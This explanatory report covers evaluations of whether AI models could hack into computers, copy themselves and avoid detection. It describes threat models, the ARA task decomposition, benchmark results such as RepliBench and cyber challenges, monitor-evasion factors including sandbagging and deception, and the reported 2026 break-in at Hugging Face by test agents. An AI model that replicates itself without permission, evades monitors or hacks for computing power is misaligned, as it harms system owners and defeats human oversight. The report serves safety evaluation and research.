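# Evaluating Whether an AI Model Could Hack Its Way to Computing Power, Copy Itself and Avoid Detection

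## The scenario and why it is taken seriously

Autonomous replication is a scenario in which an AI model gains control of computers it has no right to use and starts copies of itself there, which keep running without a person directing them. In the form that concerns security researchers, the model gets in by exploiting security flaws, and the copies survive because nobody notices them or nobody manages to remove them all. AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute have tested models for the skills this would take. Specialists disagree, sometimes sharply, about how much harm would follow if a model had those skills.

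A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model. Developers of the strongest models mostly keep the weights on servers they control and let customers use the model over the internet. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights. Weights by themselves only turn an input into an output, so developers add a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Self-replication means a model setting up a working copy of itself on another computer. The copy needs the weights, a harness and hardware that can run both.

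Computer worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine over a network, already exist. One of them, WannaCry, disrupted hospitals and companies around the world in 2017. A traditional worm exploits flaws its author chose in advance, and it stops spreading once administrators patch them. An AI agent could look for whatever flaws each machine has, so no single patch would stop it. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, described such an agent as "a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. However, the model that does the planning is large. In the experiment the article covered, the weights came to about 119 gigabytes, and the receiving machine needs graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) with enough memory to hold them.

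### Two versions of the scenario

In security, a threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, how, and under what conditions. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two threat models for self-replication, one in which people release a self-replicating agent on purpose and one in which an agent begins replicating on its own initiative. The paper comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. In its experiment, models completed the whole sequence of hacking and self-replication against deliberately vulnerable machines.

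It is easy to imagine someone releasing such a model deliberately. Self-spreading malware is already common, and Air and colleagues list motives that criminal and state-aligned groups would have for using a more adaptable kind, including gathering intelligence, evading sanctions, and keeping access to a network while its owners try to clean it up. An attacker who uses an open-weight model also already has the weights.

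A rogue agent has more to overcome. It would have to get its own weights off the developer's servers, or recreate something equivalent, and the most capable models may need a lot of specialised hardware. It would also have to be inclined to do this. Air and colleagues repeat a long-standing argument that training on long tasks may favour self-preservation, because an agent does better at such tasks the longer it keeps running and the more resources it controls. The evidence they cite for this prediction is mixed. Models have tried to copy themselves in experiments that set up a particular trigger, but the AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts.

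Evaluators therefore distinguish capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, from propensity, which is how likely it is to try something without being told to. Both versions of the scenario require the same capabilities, because someone or something has to break in, move the weights and start the copy. Propensity matters only when no person has given the order, so a finding that a model never attempts replication unprompted is reassuring about rogue agents but not about a criminal who tells the model to replicate.

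Some cases fall between the two versions. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from new technologies, described a system that bends the rules to accomplish its goals and finds a way to run on outside hardware. In that case a person set the goal but did not ask the system to copy itself. The best-known incident of 2026 also falls in between. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ABC News that these agents did what their training had taught them to do, inside a test environment with very lax security. If he is right, calling the agents "rogue" wrongly blames them for problems with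 their training and the test's security.

An attack by a criminal's AI agent and one by a rogue agent could look the same to outsiders. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, has run an exercise in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers during a global cyberattack by AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a key need was to establish who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it.

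### Where the idea comes from

Fears that machines would slip out of human control are older than the software. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from people, as Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, recalls. Evaluators still needed a list of abilities to look for. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, supplied one and named it autonomous replication and adaptation, usually shortened to ARA. They belonged to the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit; the team later became the independent evaluator METR. Under their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without help:

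- earn money, for instance by freelance work or by crime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The definition leaves out some things that a reader might expect, including escape. A system can meet the ARA threshold without being able to get its weights away from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues chose this deliberately, because weights can leak or be stolen, and the model would then not need to escape. They wanted the threshold to remain useful for judging the danger after a theft.

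Hacking isn't necessary either, because an agent could earn money legally and rent its machines. The list also doesn't mention hiding, though an agent that adapts to obstacles would presumably have to adapt to people looking for it. The scenario of a model that hacks its way to computing power and avoids detection therefore overlaps with ARA, but it requires more skill at hacking and concealment and less at business.

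The concern was as much about not knowing how much harm a model could do as about any specific harm. While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer knows roughly how many copies exist, how long they have been running and what tools they have, and can use this to estimate the worst they might do. Kinniment and colleagues argued that this becomes much harder once copies multiply outside human control, because an assessor would have to consider what the model could accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies might spend their earnings on making more copies, on further training or on better harnesses, and might possibly train more advanced successors. They could also do serious damage at that scale with crude methods, such as ransomware, blackmail and paying people to commit crimes.

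The concern was about later systems. The agents the team built from early 2023 models completed only the easiest of its test tasks, and the team judged them far from capable of ARA.

### The dispute over how much it matters

The scenario causes alarm because copies would be hard to shut down. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, though this is getting less simple. Strong systems run across many machines, and companies are experimenting with layers of automatic shutdown, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Copies on strangers' computers would be harder to stop. Air and colleagues write that there would be "no single off switch", only a growing population of agents that no one owns. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told *The Guardian* that the world was quickly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue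 AI, as quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

The fullest argument on this side comes from an older paper, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, by Segerie and Gédéon (2024) of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. They argued that ARA with full adaptation would be a point of no return. If a GPU costs one dollar an hour, an agent that can reliably earn more than that can pay for its own existence and spend the surplus on another copy, which does the same. The number of copies then grows exponentially until something limits it. Segerie and Gédéon expected a plateau, but argued that the remaining copies would be like an endemic virus, which needs to persist in only one place to spread again. Shutting down the internet to get rid of them, they argued, would cut the supply lines that feed cities.

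An agent that steals computers pays nothing for them, and its growth depends on whether each copy produces, on average, more than one successor before defenders find and remove it. Epidemiologists apply the same test to infections. Nobody has measured the average number of successors for AI agents on the open internet, and it would vary with the quality of the defence.

Segerie and Gédéon went beyond the claim that copies could persist, and argued that selection would favour those best at preserving themselves. They put the probability of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60 percent if AI reached full adaptation. They based that figure on personal judgement and did not calculate it from a model.

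Governments lack good tools for stopping a rogue AI that has spread around the world. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, explored what the United States could do alone and at short notice. The three options were a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere that damages electronics below), a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools built to counter the rogue system. The first two would do enormous harm whether or not they stopped the AI.

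Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the best-known answer in a reply to Segerie and Gédéon. Ngo did not find ARA a compelling threat model. He argued that replicating agents would have to live at the fringes of society and fend off constant efforts to detect them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they became rich enough to spend large sums, they would have to fool law enforcement too. Ngo granted that a superintelligence could do all this. For models around human level or slightly above, he thought the greater danger came from the millions of other models that people deploy deliberately, some of them on very sensitive work, because those models would be in a position to do harm without hiding or stealing anything.

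Several security specialists reach a similar view on practical grounds. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science in 2026 that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that the most powerful models then needed too many resources to replicate themselves. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Watkins thought the nearer danger was criminals using agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack. Futurism reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, said Palisade's test machines were "like soft jelly" and expected much less frightening results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

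One early reply to Ngo, in the discussion beneath *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, conceded that human defences would slow the copies a lot. Another worry in the thread was that somebody might release a system whose only goal is to copy itself as much as possible. Such a system would only have to cover its costs, not keep pace with the leading companies. This weakens the part of Ngo's argument about competition but not the part about scale.

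The two sides are often answering different questions, one about whether anyone could remove every copy and the other about whether the surviving copies could do much. If a few hundred copies survived and nobody could remove them, Segerie and Gédéon would be right about shutdown and Ngo would be right about the consequences. Ngo argues that the copies can do no more than their computing power allows, which is the kind of bound Kinniment and colleagues feared losing, and it seems reasonable for now. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs, and they think the main bottleneck is probably finding ones an agent could break into. They also point out that capable models are shrinking while the number of GPUs in use grows, so the bound loosens with time.

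The argument became public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports Amodei's warning that a more capable version of the group of agents behind the Hugging Face break-in might be able to seize computers across the internet within six to twelve months. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports that some experts thought such a takeover might not be feasible. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne, told ABC News that the break-in showed negligence, not an exceptionally capable AI. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, had found early signs of some of the relevant abilities,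 though not at levels that could enable a loss of control. Veiga notes that it called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

Part of the disagreement is about why researchers introduced ARA. Ngo replied that they meant it mainly as a benchmark, something that roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure, and that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2023 report, regretted how far people had come to treat it as a threat in its own right. The report only partly supports this. Kinniment and colleagues presented ARA as something to measure and forecast, but they also wrote that systems capable of it could have wide-reaching consequences that are hard to anticipate. If Ngo is right, the tests keep much of their value even for someone who finds the scenario far-fetched, because a model that can break into systems, manage its own infrastructure and recover from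 failure could use those skills in other harmful ways, including from inside the company that built it.

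## How the scenario is divided into parts that can be tested

Evaluators can't test the whole scenario directly, because they would have to release a model onto other people's computers and see whether anyone could remove it. Instead, they break the scenario into the conditions it needs and test the ones they can reproduce safely. A component test covers one skill, such as installing a model on an unfamiliar machine. In an end-to-end test, the model must complete a sequence of steps in one run, covering as much of the scenario as fits inside a closed network. The conclusions that either kind of test can support depend heavily on how well the evaluators divided the scenario.

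### From a harmful outcome to a test

Nuclear engineers have long used fault tree analysis, which traces an undesired "top event" back to its root causes, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains. Logic gates connect the causes, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough on their own.

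For this scenario the top event might be that copies of a model run on computers whose owners never agreed to it, with nobody directing them, for long enough to do serious harm. An evaluator would have to put numbers on "long enough" and "serious", because a much weaker model could keep one copy going for an hour. Four conditions then sit under an AND gate:

- the agent can get hold of a set of weights;
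- it can gain the use of a computer able to run them;
- it can get a working copy started there;
- the copy survives, because nobody notices it or because nobody manages to remove it.

If no person has ordered the model to do this, a fifth condition is that the model is inclined to do it. Some conditions can be met in more than one way. For example, an agent might gain the use of a computer by breaking into one, renting one, or persuading a person to supply one, so these belong under an OR gate. Renting divides further, since it requires both money and an account.

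The analyst keeps dividing the scenario until each condition is small enough to write a test for. The tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

Tests rarely measure a condition of the scenario directly. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two steps that evaluators often treat as one. Decomposition breaks a broad claim into narrower ones, which must together cover everything that matters. Substitution replaces a claim about the world with a claim about a test, and is sound only if the test resembles the world closely enough. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to state and defend both assumptions, for example by asking experts or by measuring how people of known skill do on the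 same tasks. Their template deals with people using AI for cyberattacks, but the same reasoning applies to this scenario.

The 2023 ARA tests used a substitute task for one of the four abilities, installing one's own weights on new systems. Kinniment and colleagues built their agents on GPT-4 and Claude, which they could reach only through the developers' online services, so the task was to set up GPT-J, a small open-weight model, on a rented server. Passing shows that an agent can install a model, but not that it could install one as large as itself.

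Evaluators also have to choose how hard to make the tests. Goemans and colleagues recommend starting with the easiest threat model, the one in which the least sophisticated abilities could cause harm, because an AI model that can't carry it out is unlikely to be dangerous in a more demanding one. Kinniment and colleagues similarly chose 12 tasks that they judged easier than ARA, and were fairly confident that any agent capable of ARA would solve most or all of them. Consistent failure on such tasks is good evidence that a model isn't capable of ARA, but success doesn't show that it is.

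### What the published divisions include

Several ways of dividing the scenario recur in published work. Kinniment and colleagues listed four abilities that make up autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). The UK AI Security Institute groups its replication tests into obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research separate propensity from capability, then divide capability into hacking and copying, and copying into the agent's instructions, weights and harness.

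The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by the evaluator METR, assesses rogue deployments inside AI companies in terms of means, motive and opportunity. A rogue deployment is a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Means are the harmful actions agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards in place.

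A fifth division treats hiding as a separate part. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides loss of control into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion.

| Division | Parts | What it covers well | What it omits | Evasion of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinniment and colleagues | Earning money; getting computing power; installing and improving itself; replacing a failed strategy | Self-support and adaptation | Getting the weights (left out on purpose); propensity | Not named |
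| UK AI Security Institute | Obtaining weights; obtaining computing power; replicating; persisting | The route from one machine to the next, and staying there | Adaptation as a separate part; propensity | Not a part, though the Institute says real replication would require it |
| Air and colleagues | Propensity; capability, split into hacking and copying | Breaking in; what a complete copy consists of | Earning money; persisting; finding targets | Not a part; discussed as a problem for defenders |
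| METR | Means; motive; opportunity | Inclination, and the safeguards around the model | The headings name no technical steps | Falls under opportunity, and is built into the definition of a rogue deployment |
| Huang and colleagues | Misaligned motive; harm-enabling capability; monitoring evasion | Inclination and concealment | Copying and computing power as separate parts | One of the three factors |

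These divisions describe different outcomes, so a model could qualify under one but not another. An agent that breaks into a server and starts a copy there has done what Air and colleagues set out to test, but it is not capable of ARA if it can't earn enough money to keep running. A rogue deployment could consist of agents running on the company's own machines, where the weights already are, so it wouldn't require stealing or moving them.

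Sources also define "self-replication" differently. The UK AI Security Institute describes it as models creating copies of themselves without explicit prompting. This definition includes propensity, although the four parts the institute tests all concern capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires an agent to deploy a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision, including the weights, application code and software environment needed to run it. A headline saying that a model "can self-replicate" could be based on either definition, or on a test in which the agent installed a different model rather than a copy of itself.

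### Why hiding is hard to place

Concealment is a large part of what makes this scenario frightening, but most of the divisions have no separate part for it. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that a system replicating in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence while remaining undetected. The closest of the four parts in its division is "persisting", which concerns keeping access to a machine. An agent that keeps access for a long time on an unwatched machine could lose it within minutes on a monitored one.

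One reason for the gap is that evasion depends on the defender as well as the model. Evaluators don't need to build a defender to test whether a model can write a program, but to test whether it can stay hidden, they must specify who is looking, with what tools, and how quickly they respond. The 2025 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* divides self-replication risk into environment, threat source and capability. The environment category can cover the defender because it includes access controls and security mechanisms. The 2026 version also mentions active evasion of detection, but as a more worrying form of self-replication, not a requirement for it.

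Huang and colleagues went furthest in making evasion measurable. They divided it into five aspects: the model's awareness of its situation, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), deception, persuasion, and sabotage of the controls. In their trials, a second AI model read the complete record of what an agent had done, and the agent counted as evading detection if this monitor missed its misbehaviour. This is a reasonable stand-in for an AI company watching its own agents, but a poor one for a hospital or small firm whose server an agent has entered. Such a victim has no record of the agent's reasoning and would have to notice odd network traffic or a busy processor. A model that evades one kind of observer might therefore not evade the other.

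Hiding should also be tested as part of every step, rather than as a last step. The agent could be discovered while it is getting the weights, getting into the machine or installing the copy, and discovery at any of these points can end the attempt. A fault tree should therefore include "nobody intervenes in time" alongside every step. Timing matters as much as discovery, because an alarm that someone reads a day late may not stop the attempt.

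### Putting the parts back together

Suppose that a model passes a separate test for each of the four necessary conditions 80 percent of the time. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the tests are independent, meaning that success on one makes success on another neither more nor less likely, the chance of completing all four in one attempt is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41,

or 41 percent. Four scores of 80 percent look like a model that can nearly do the job, yet on this assumption it would fail more often than not. If each step also had a 90 percent chance of passing unnoticed, again independently, the figure would drop to about 27 percent.

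Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, the four scores of 80 percent are compatible with any overall success rate from 20 to 80 percent. At the high end, the model fails every step on the same fifth of its attempts, perhaps because it can't handle unfamiliar machines, and succeeds at every step on the rest. At the low end, its failures never overlap, so each step fails on a different fifth of the attempts and only the remaining fifth succeeds. The four scores alone aren't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

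The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities. Writing A, B, C and D for success at the four steps, and reading the upright bar as "given", it is

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A, B and C).

Component tests seldom measure these later terms. An evaluator who tests step C usually prepares the starting point by hand, with a clean machine and valid accounts, as Kinniment and colleagues did when they gave agents account credentials for most of their tasks. In a real attempt, the agent would start step C from whatever mess it had made at step B, with less time and working memory left. This lowers the true figure. Other kinds of dependence raise it. The same general skills, such as reading an error message and trying something else, help at every step, and a model that has completed two hard steps probably has them.

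Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks with varied obstacles to avoid highly correlated measurements, which would all jump at once when a single ability improved. This variety makes the scores more informative, but it does not make the steps independent.

Repeated attempts further complicate the calculation. With a 41 percent chance each time, five independent attempts would give a 93 percent chance of at least one success. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the number of attempts separate from the chance that an attempt works. Its method, tested mainly on cyberattacks by people using AI, estimates how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each required tactic is to succeed, and how much damage follows. For a self-copying agent, the number of attempts is especially hard to estimate because every successful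 copy can make its own. Extra attempts may also help less than the 93 percent figure suggests, because repeated failures have common causes too and each one gives a defender another chance to notice.

Huang and colleagues found some evidence that scores on the parts predict success at the whole scenario. They multiplied their three factor scores, so a score near zero on any factor brings the combined score close to zero. They then compared the result with how often 13 models completed harmful tasks unnoticed in contained simulations. Across models the correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It fell to 0.57 when they compared individual scenarios as well as models. These results are encouraging, but the simulations favoured the method somewhat because each scenario combined one aspect from each of the three factors, and a case counted only if the agent both achieved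 the harmful objective and escaped the monitor. The combined score is also an index rather than a probability, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the factors does not capture the finer interactions between them.

### The objection that the parts are the wrong thing to study

Some safety researchers doubt that this kind of division suits the problem. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue that the step-by-step method works for cyberattacks because security specialists have a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and decades of records from which to estimate probabilities. For loss of control, they write, there is no established way to break the pathway into measurable steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of propensity are too immature to supply reliable numbers. Murray and colleagues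 are more hopeful and intend their method to cover loss of control, though they accept that it may need adapting for other areas.

Carlucci and colleagues also object that fault trees trace an accident to the failure of individual parts, while many accidents come from interactions between parts that are each working as designed. Their example is an AI company that uses its own coding agents. Reviewers come to trust the agent's work, access rules loosen one exception at a time, and a monitoring system that works correctly raises its alarm too late to matter. When they pieced together a typical company's controls from published documents, they found that the controls included an authority to pause or restrict AI systems but named no person or body to exercise it, a gap that no test of a model would reveal.

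The objection is weakest for breaking into a computer, which is an ordinary cyberattack covered by the catalogues and records that Carlucci and colleagues describe. They are right that nothing comparable exists for an agent's inclination to escape or for a population of copies surviving among real defenders. The division into steps therefore seems most trustworthy for the early, technical part of the sequence. For the rest, it is better seen as a way of organising what is not known. This is still useful because, as Murray and colleagues point out, a written-out model shows where the uncertainty is largest and which further test would reduce it most, and it can reveal that a skill of little concern alone becomes dangerous in combination with another.

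According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require a system to combine several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. Short component tests can miss a weakness in that kind of sustained work, so separate scores should be interpreted cautiously. This is one reason evaluators also run end-to-end tests.

### Alternative routes

A failed test matters more when the condition it tests is necessary than when it is one of several alternatives. A model that truly cannot meet a necessary condition cannot complete the scenario, however good it is at everything else, whereas a model that cannot meet one of several alternative conditions could still complete the scenario by meeting another.

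Suppose the evaluators in the invented example had tested only one way of gaining a computer, renting, and the model had failed every time. Multiplying the scores would give zero, which would be accurate for renting but could be badly misleading for the whole scenario. If the model could also break into a suitable machine half the time, and still passed the other three tests 80 percent of the time, its chance of completing the sequence would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 26 percent.

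To rule out the outcome, an evaluator therefore has to consider every combination of conditions sufficient to produce it. Fault tree analysts call a combination with no unnecessary conditions a minimal cut set. One consists of public weights, a break-in, a working installation and survival. Another replaces the public weights with stolen ones and the break-in with a rented machine. Inability makes the model safe only if every combination includes at least one condition the model cannot meet, and the evaluator can check only the combinations somebody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues make this weakness explicit by attaching to each decomposition a side-claim that the list is complete. They concede that developers may be unable to foresee the threat models for attacks unlike any seen before, and would have to watch for new ones after release.

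Agents sometimes find a route that the researchers left out. Air and colleagues recorded progress as a series of milestones, in which logging in to the target machine came just before gaining full control of it. In one set of 114 runs, 90 agents logged in but 107 gained full control, because the flaw in that machine let agents skip the login, which the researchers had treated as a necessary step. Testing only the login would have underestimated how far the agents could get.

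Bottleneck analysis is the search for conditions that every route shares, which are more useful to defenders and evaluators than conditions specific to one route. In this scenario, the best candidates have been hardware that can run the weights and survival after arrival, since a copy seemed to need both whichever route it took.

### When a changed assumption removes a test

Hardware stops being a bottleneck if the copy does not contain a model. A change in the threat model can also make some tests irrelevant. If a closed model acting on its own initiative repeatedly failed to steal its weights, that would be reassuring, but the same test is irrelevant to an open-weight model, whose weights are already public. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agents downloaded the published weights instead of copying them from the machine they were on. If a criminal launches the agent, the test of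 propensity is also irrelevant.

The scenario changes more radically for agents that rely on a company's model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes agents built with OpenClaw, a free, open-source harness that became popular early that year. Such an agent sends each decision over the internet to a model run by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The character and instructions that distinguish it from other agents are stored in text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. To replicate, the agent copies these files to another computer and starts the harness there. The new copy calls the same commercial model as the old one.

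The agent's files are more than two million times smaller than the 119 gigabytes of weights in Palisade's experiment, and an ordinary server without graphics processors can run the copy. Tests of stealing weights, moving them and setting up a model on specialised hardware therefore don't apply to this kind of agent. Even if a company kept its weights perfectly secure, thousands of unwanted copies of the agent could still use its model. Whether this counts as self-replication depends partly on the definition, since only the agent is copied and the model stays where it was.

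Unlike a model with its own weights, however, the copy depends on continued access to a model, which it usually has to pay for. The provider handles every request and can cut the copy off. The post notes other places to intervene, including the hosting service and the agent's source of money, and judges that shutting such agents down could be anywhere from simple to very difficult. An agent might make this harder by changing providers or switching to an open-weight model. The post considers the danger closer to that of computer viruses than to that of a model escaping with its weights, but expects it to arrive sooner because it requires less skill. The files are also easy to alter, so selection among copies could begin more easily.

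The post proposes tests to suit this variant:

- Can the agent build a hosting service that would be hard to shut down?
- If somebody else has built one, can it open an account there, pay for it and get itself running?
- Can it then keep itself going for, say, a week?
- How often does it try to do these things, across a range of personalities?
- Can it, and does it, go on to make further copies?

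This list still includes survival and propensity, but it omits everything to do with weights. Evasion again means something different, because the most important observer is now the model's provider, which has to pick out a few unwanted agents among many legitimate customers.

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests had already allowed for such agents under the label "API only", as the post acknowledges. They measure weight theft separately from obtaining money and computing power, so a reader can drop the tests that don't apply to a given threat model. In a single average, very poor performance at stealing weights would lower a model's score even if the agent never had to steal any.

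## Tests of separate skills

Researchers have tested AI agents on the separate skills needed for replication since 2023, and on hacking skills for about as long. At first the agents failed all but the easiest replication tasks. By the end of 2026 the best models were breaking into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, and evaluators were struggling to build new tests fast enough. Recent evidence is much scarcer for the later stages of replication, when a copy has to start up on someone else's machine and keep running.

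### The 2023 pilot

Kinniment and colleagues gave 12 tasks to four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude. Each agent attempted each task once, for a total of 48 runs. A person graded each run as complete, partially complete or not complete.

The easiest tasks were searches, such as finding a password in a set of files or looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. Harder ones included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and making a phone call through an online service. Some related directly to replication, such as writing a new agent or making sure that the agent's own program would start again after the machine restarted. The researchers rated two tasks as nearly as difficult as ARA itself. One was to retrain an open-weight model to handle longer texts. The other was a phishing attack, in which the agent had to trick a person, played by the researchers, into giving away a password.

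Human overseers watched the runs. They checked any action that would have affected the outside world before it was taken, and occasionally simulated the result. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models to refuse unethical requests, and the agents often did so. The overseers edited these refusals and let the run continue, because they were testing capability rather than propensity.

The agents solved only the easiest tasks. They often produced plausible plans and got many steps right, but on complex tasks they consistently failed to recover when something went wrong. In the restart task, the agent built on Claude guessed wrongly where its own program was stored. While checking its work, it issued a command that would have shut it down if its real program had been running on that machine.

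Kinniment and colleagues warned against assuming that later models would do as badly. They wrote that their tests did not provide good assurance about the next generation of models, meaning those trained with roughly a hundred times more effective computing power, unless evaluators ran further tests during training. Later agents could have better harnesses, additional training or larger underlying models. The researchers also knew of no evidence that scores on tests like theirs rise smoothly as models grow, so a low score did not mean that scores would stay low for several more years. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than a pre-release version of the same model.

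The pilot had other weaknesses that mattered less for its conclusion. The researchers had developed their tools partly on tasks that overlapped with the test, which may have inflated the agents' scores. Inflated scores don't matter when the agents fail anyway, but they would have undermined a finding that the agents were good at something. The pilot also gave agents only one attempt at each task, so it couldn't show how reliable they were.

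### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later built RepliBench, a larger set of 20 evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results over time for 11 of them, covering all four of its categories. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025 two models had passed 60 percent, so the warning about the next generation was justified.

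The models improved unevenly across the stages. In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models were best at simplified versions of the early steps, getting money and computing power. They struggled to replicate onto a computer and to keep their access to it. Weakness at survival was more reassuring than weakness at earning money would have been, because survival is a bottleneck.

An average over 11 tasks can conceal a lot. A model that always succeeded at seven of them and always failed the other four would score 64 percent. If the four failures were the tasks about persisting, the model would be missing something it could not do without. The margin of error is also wide. The institute treats each task as one observation and calculates

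standard error = s / √n,

where s is the standard deviation of the success rates across tasks and n is the number of tasks. For the invented model just described, s is about 0.50 and n is 11, so the standard error is about 15 percentage points. A rise from under 5 percent to over 60 percent is much too large to be noise of this kind, but a ten-point gap between two models could easily be.

The institute says the tests are simpler than reality. A model that succeeds at a simplified task might still fail at the real action, which would also have to go undetected as part of a longer sequence. Controlled tests also leave out practical obstacles such as delays, costs and the difficulty of making different systems work together. For these reasons, the institute judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, despite the rising scores.

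The scores may overstate what the models could do outside the tests, but they may also understate what the models could do on the tasks themselves. The institute acknowledges that its elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, was incomplete. It often could not give models further training, it limited their computing budget, and it did not always build a harness to suit the task.

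No newer RepliBench scores appear to be public. AISI published a great deal about hacking in 2026, but its blog listed no update to RepliBench through the end of October. In March it added a related component test, SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of the sealed environments in which developers run them. The published RepliBench figures are more than a year old and describe models several generations behind the current ones, so they don't represent the state of the art, and persisting may have become easier for models since then. Later evidence on copying comes mainly from experiments that run the whole sequence, such as Palisade's.

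*SOCK* (2025), another set of replication tests, gives each model an overall replication score and uses the results to sort models into categories. It tested a mix of open-weight and proprietary models and found significant obstacles to persistent self-replication, including difficulty keeping track of earlier information during a long task and poor decisions when several agents had to work together. This fits the RepliBench finding that models were worse at persisting than at getting started, although both findings date from 2025.

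### Isolated hacking challenges

The RepliBench tasks the institute has described involve buying computing power. Evidence on whether a model could steal it comes from cyber evaluations, which evaluators run largely because they worry about people using AI to attack computers.

Many of the tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a short piece of text hidden there. AISI has 96 narrow cyber tasks of this self-contained sort. They cover finding and exploiting flaws in software, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its original code. For comparisons with older models the institute uses a subset of 70, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* breaks down by the experience a person would need:

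- 18 tasks for someone technical who knows little about security;
- 25 for an apprentice with roughly one to three years in the field;
- 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years;
- 8 for an expert with more than ten.

In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9 percent of apprentice-level tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Two years later the best models completed half, and in 2025 a model could complete an expert-level task for the first time.

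Some tests have since become too easy for the strongest models. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (NIST is the US standards agency, and CAISI is its centre for testing AI.) The British and American evaluators were still using it to compare models in July 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives that model's score as 100 percent, so ExploitBench can no longer distinguish it from a better model.

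Finding a flaw that nobody knows about is a different skill, and here models still have room to improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular, an outside evaluator, compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty of the challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
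| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

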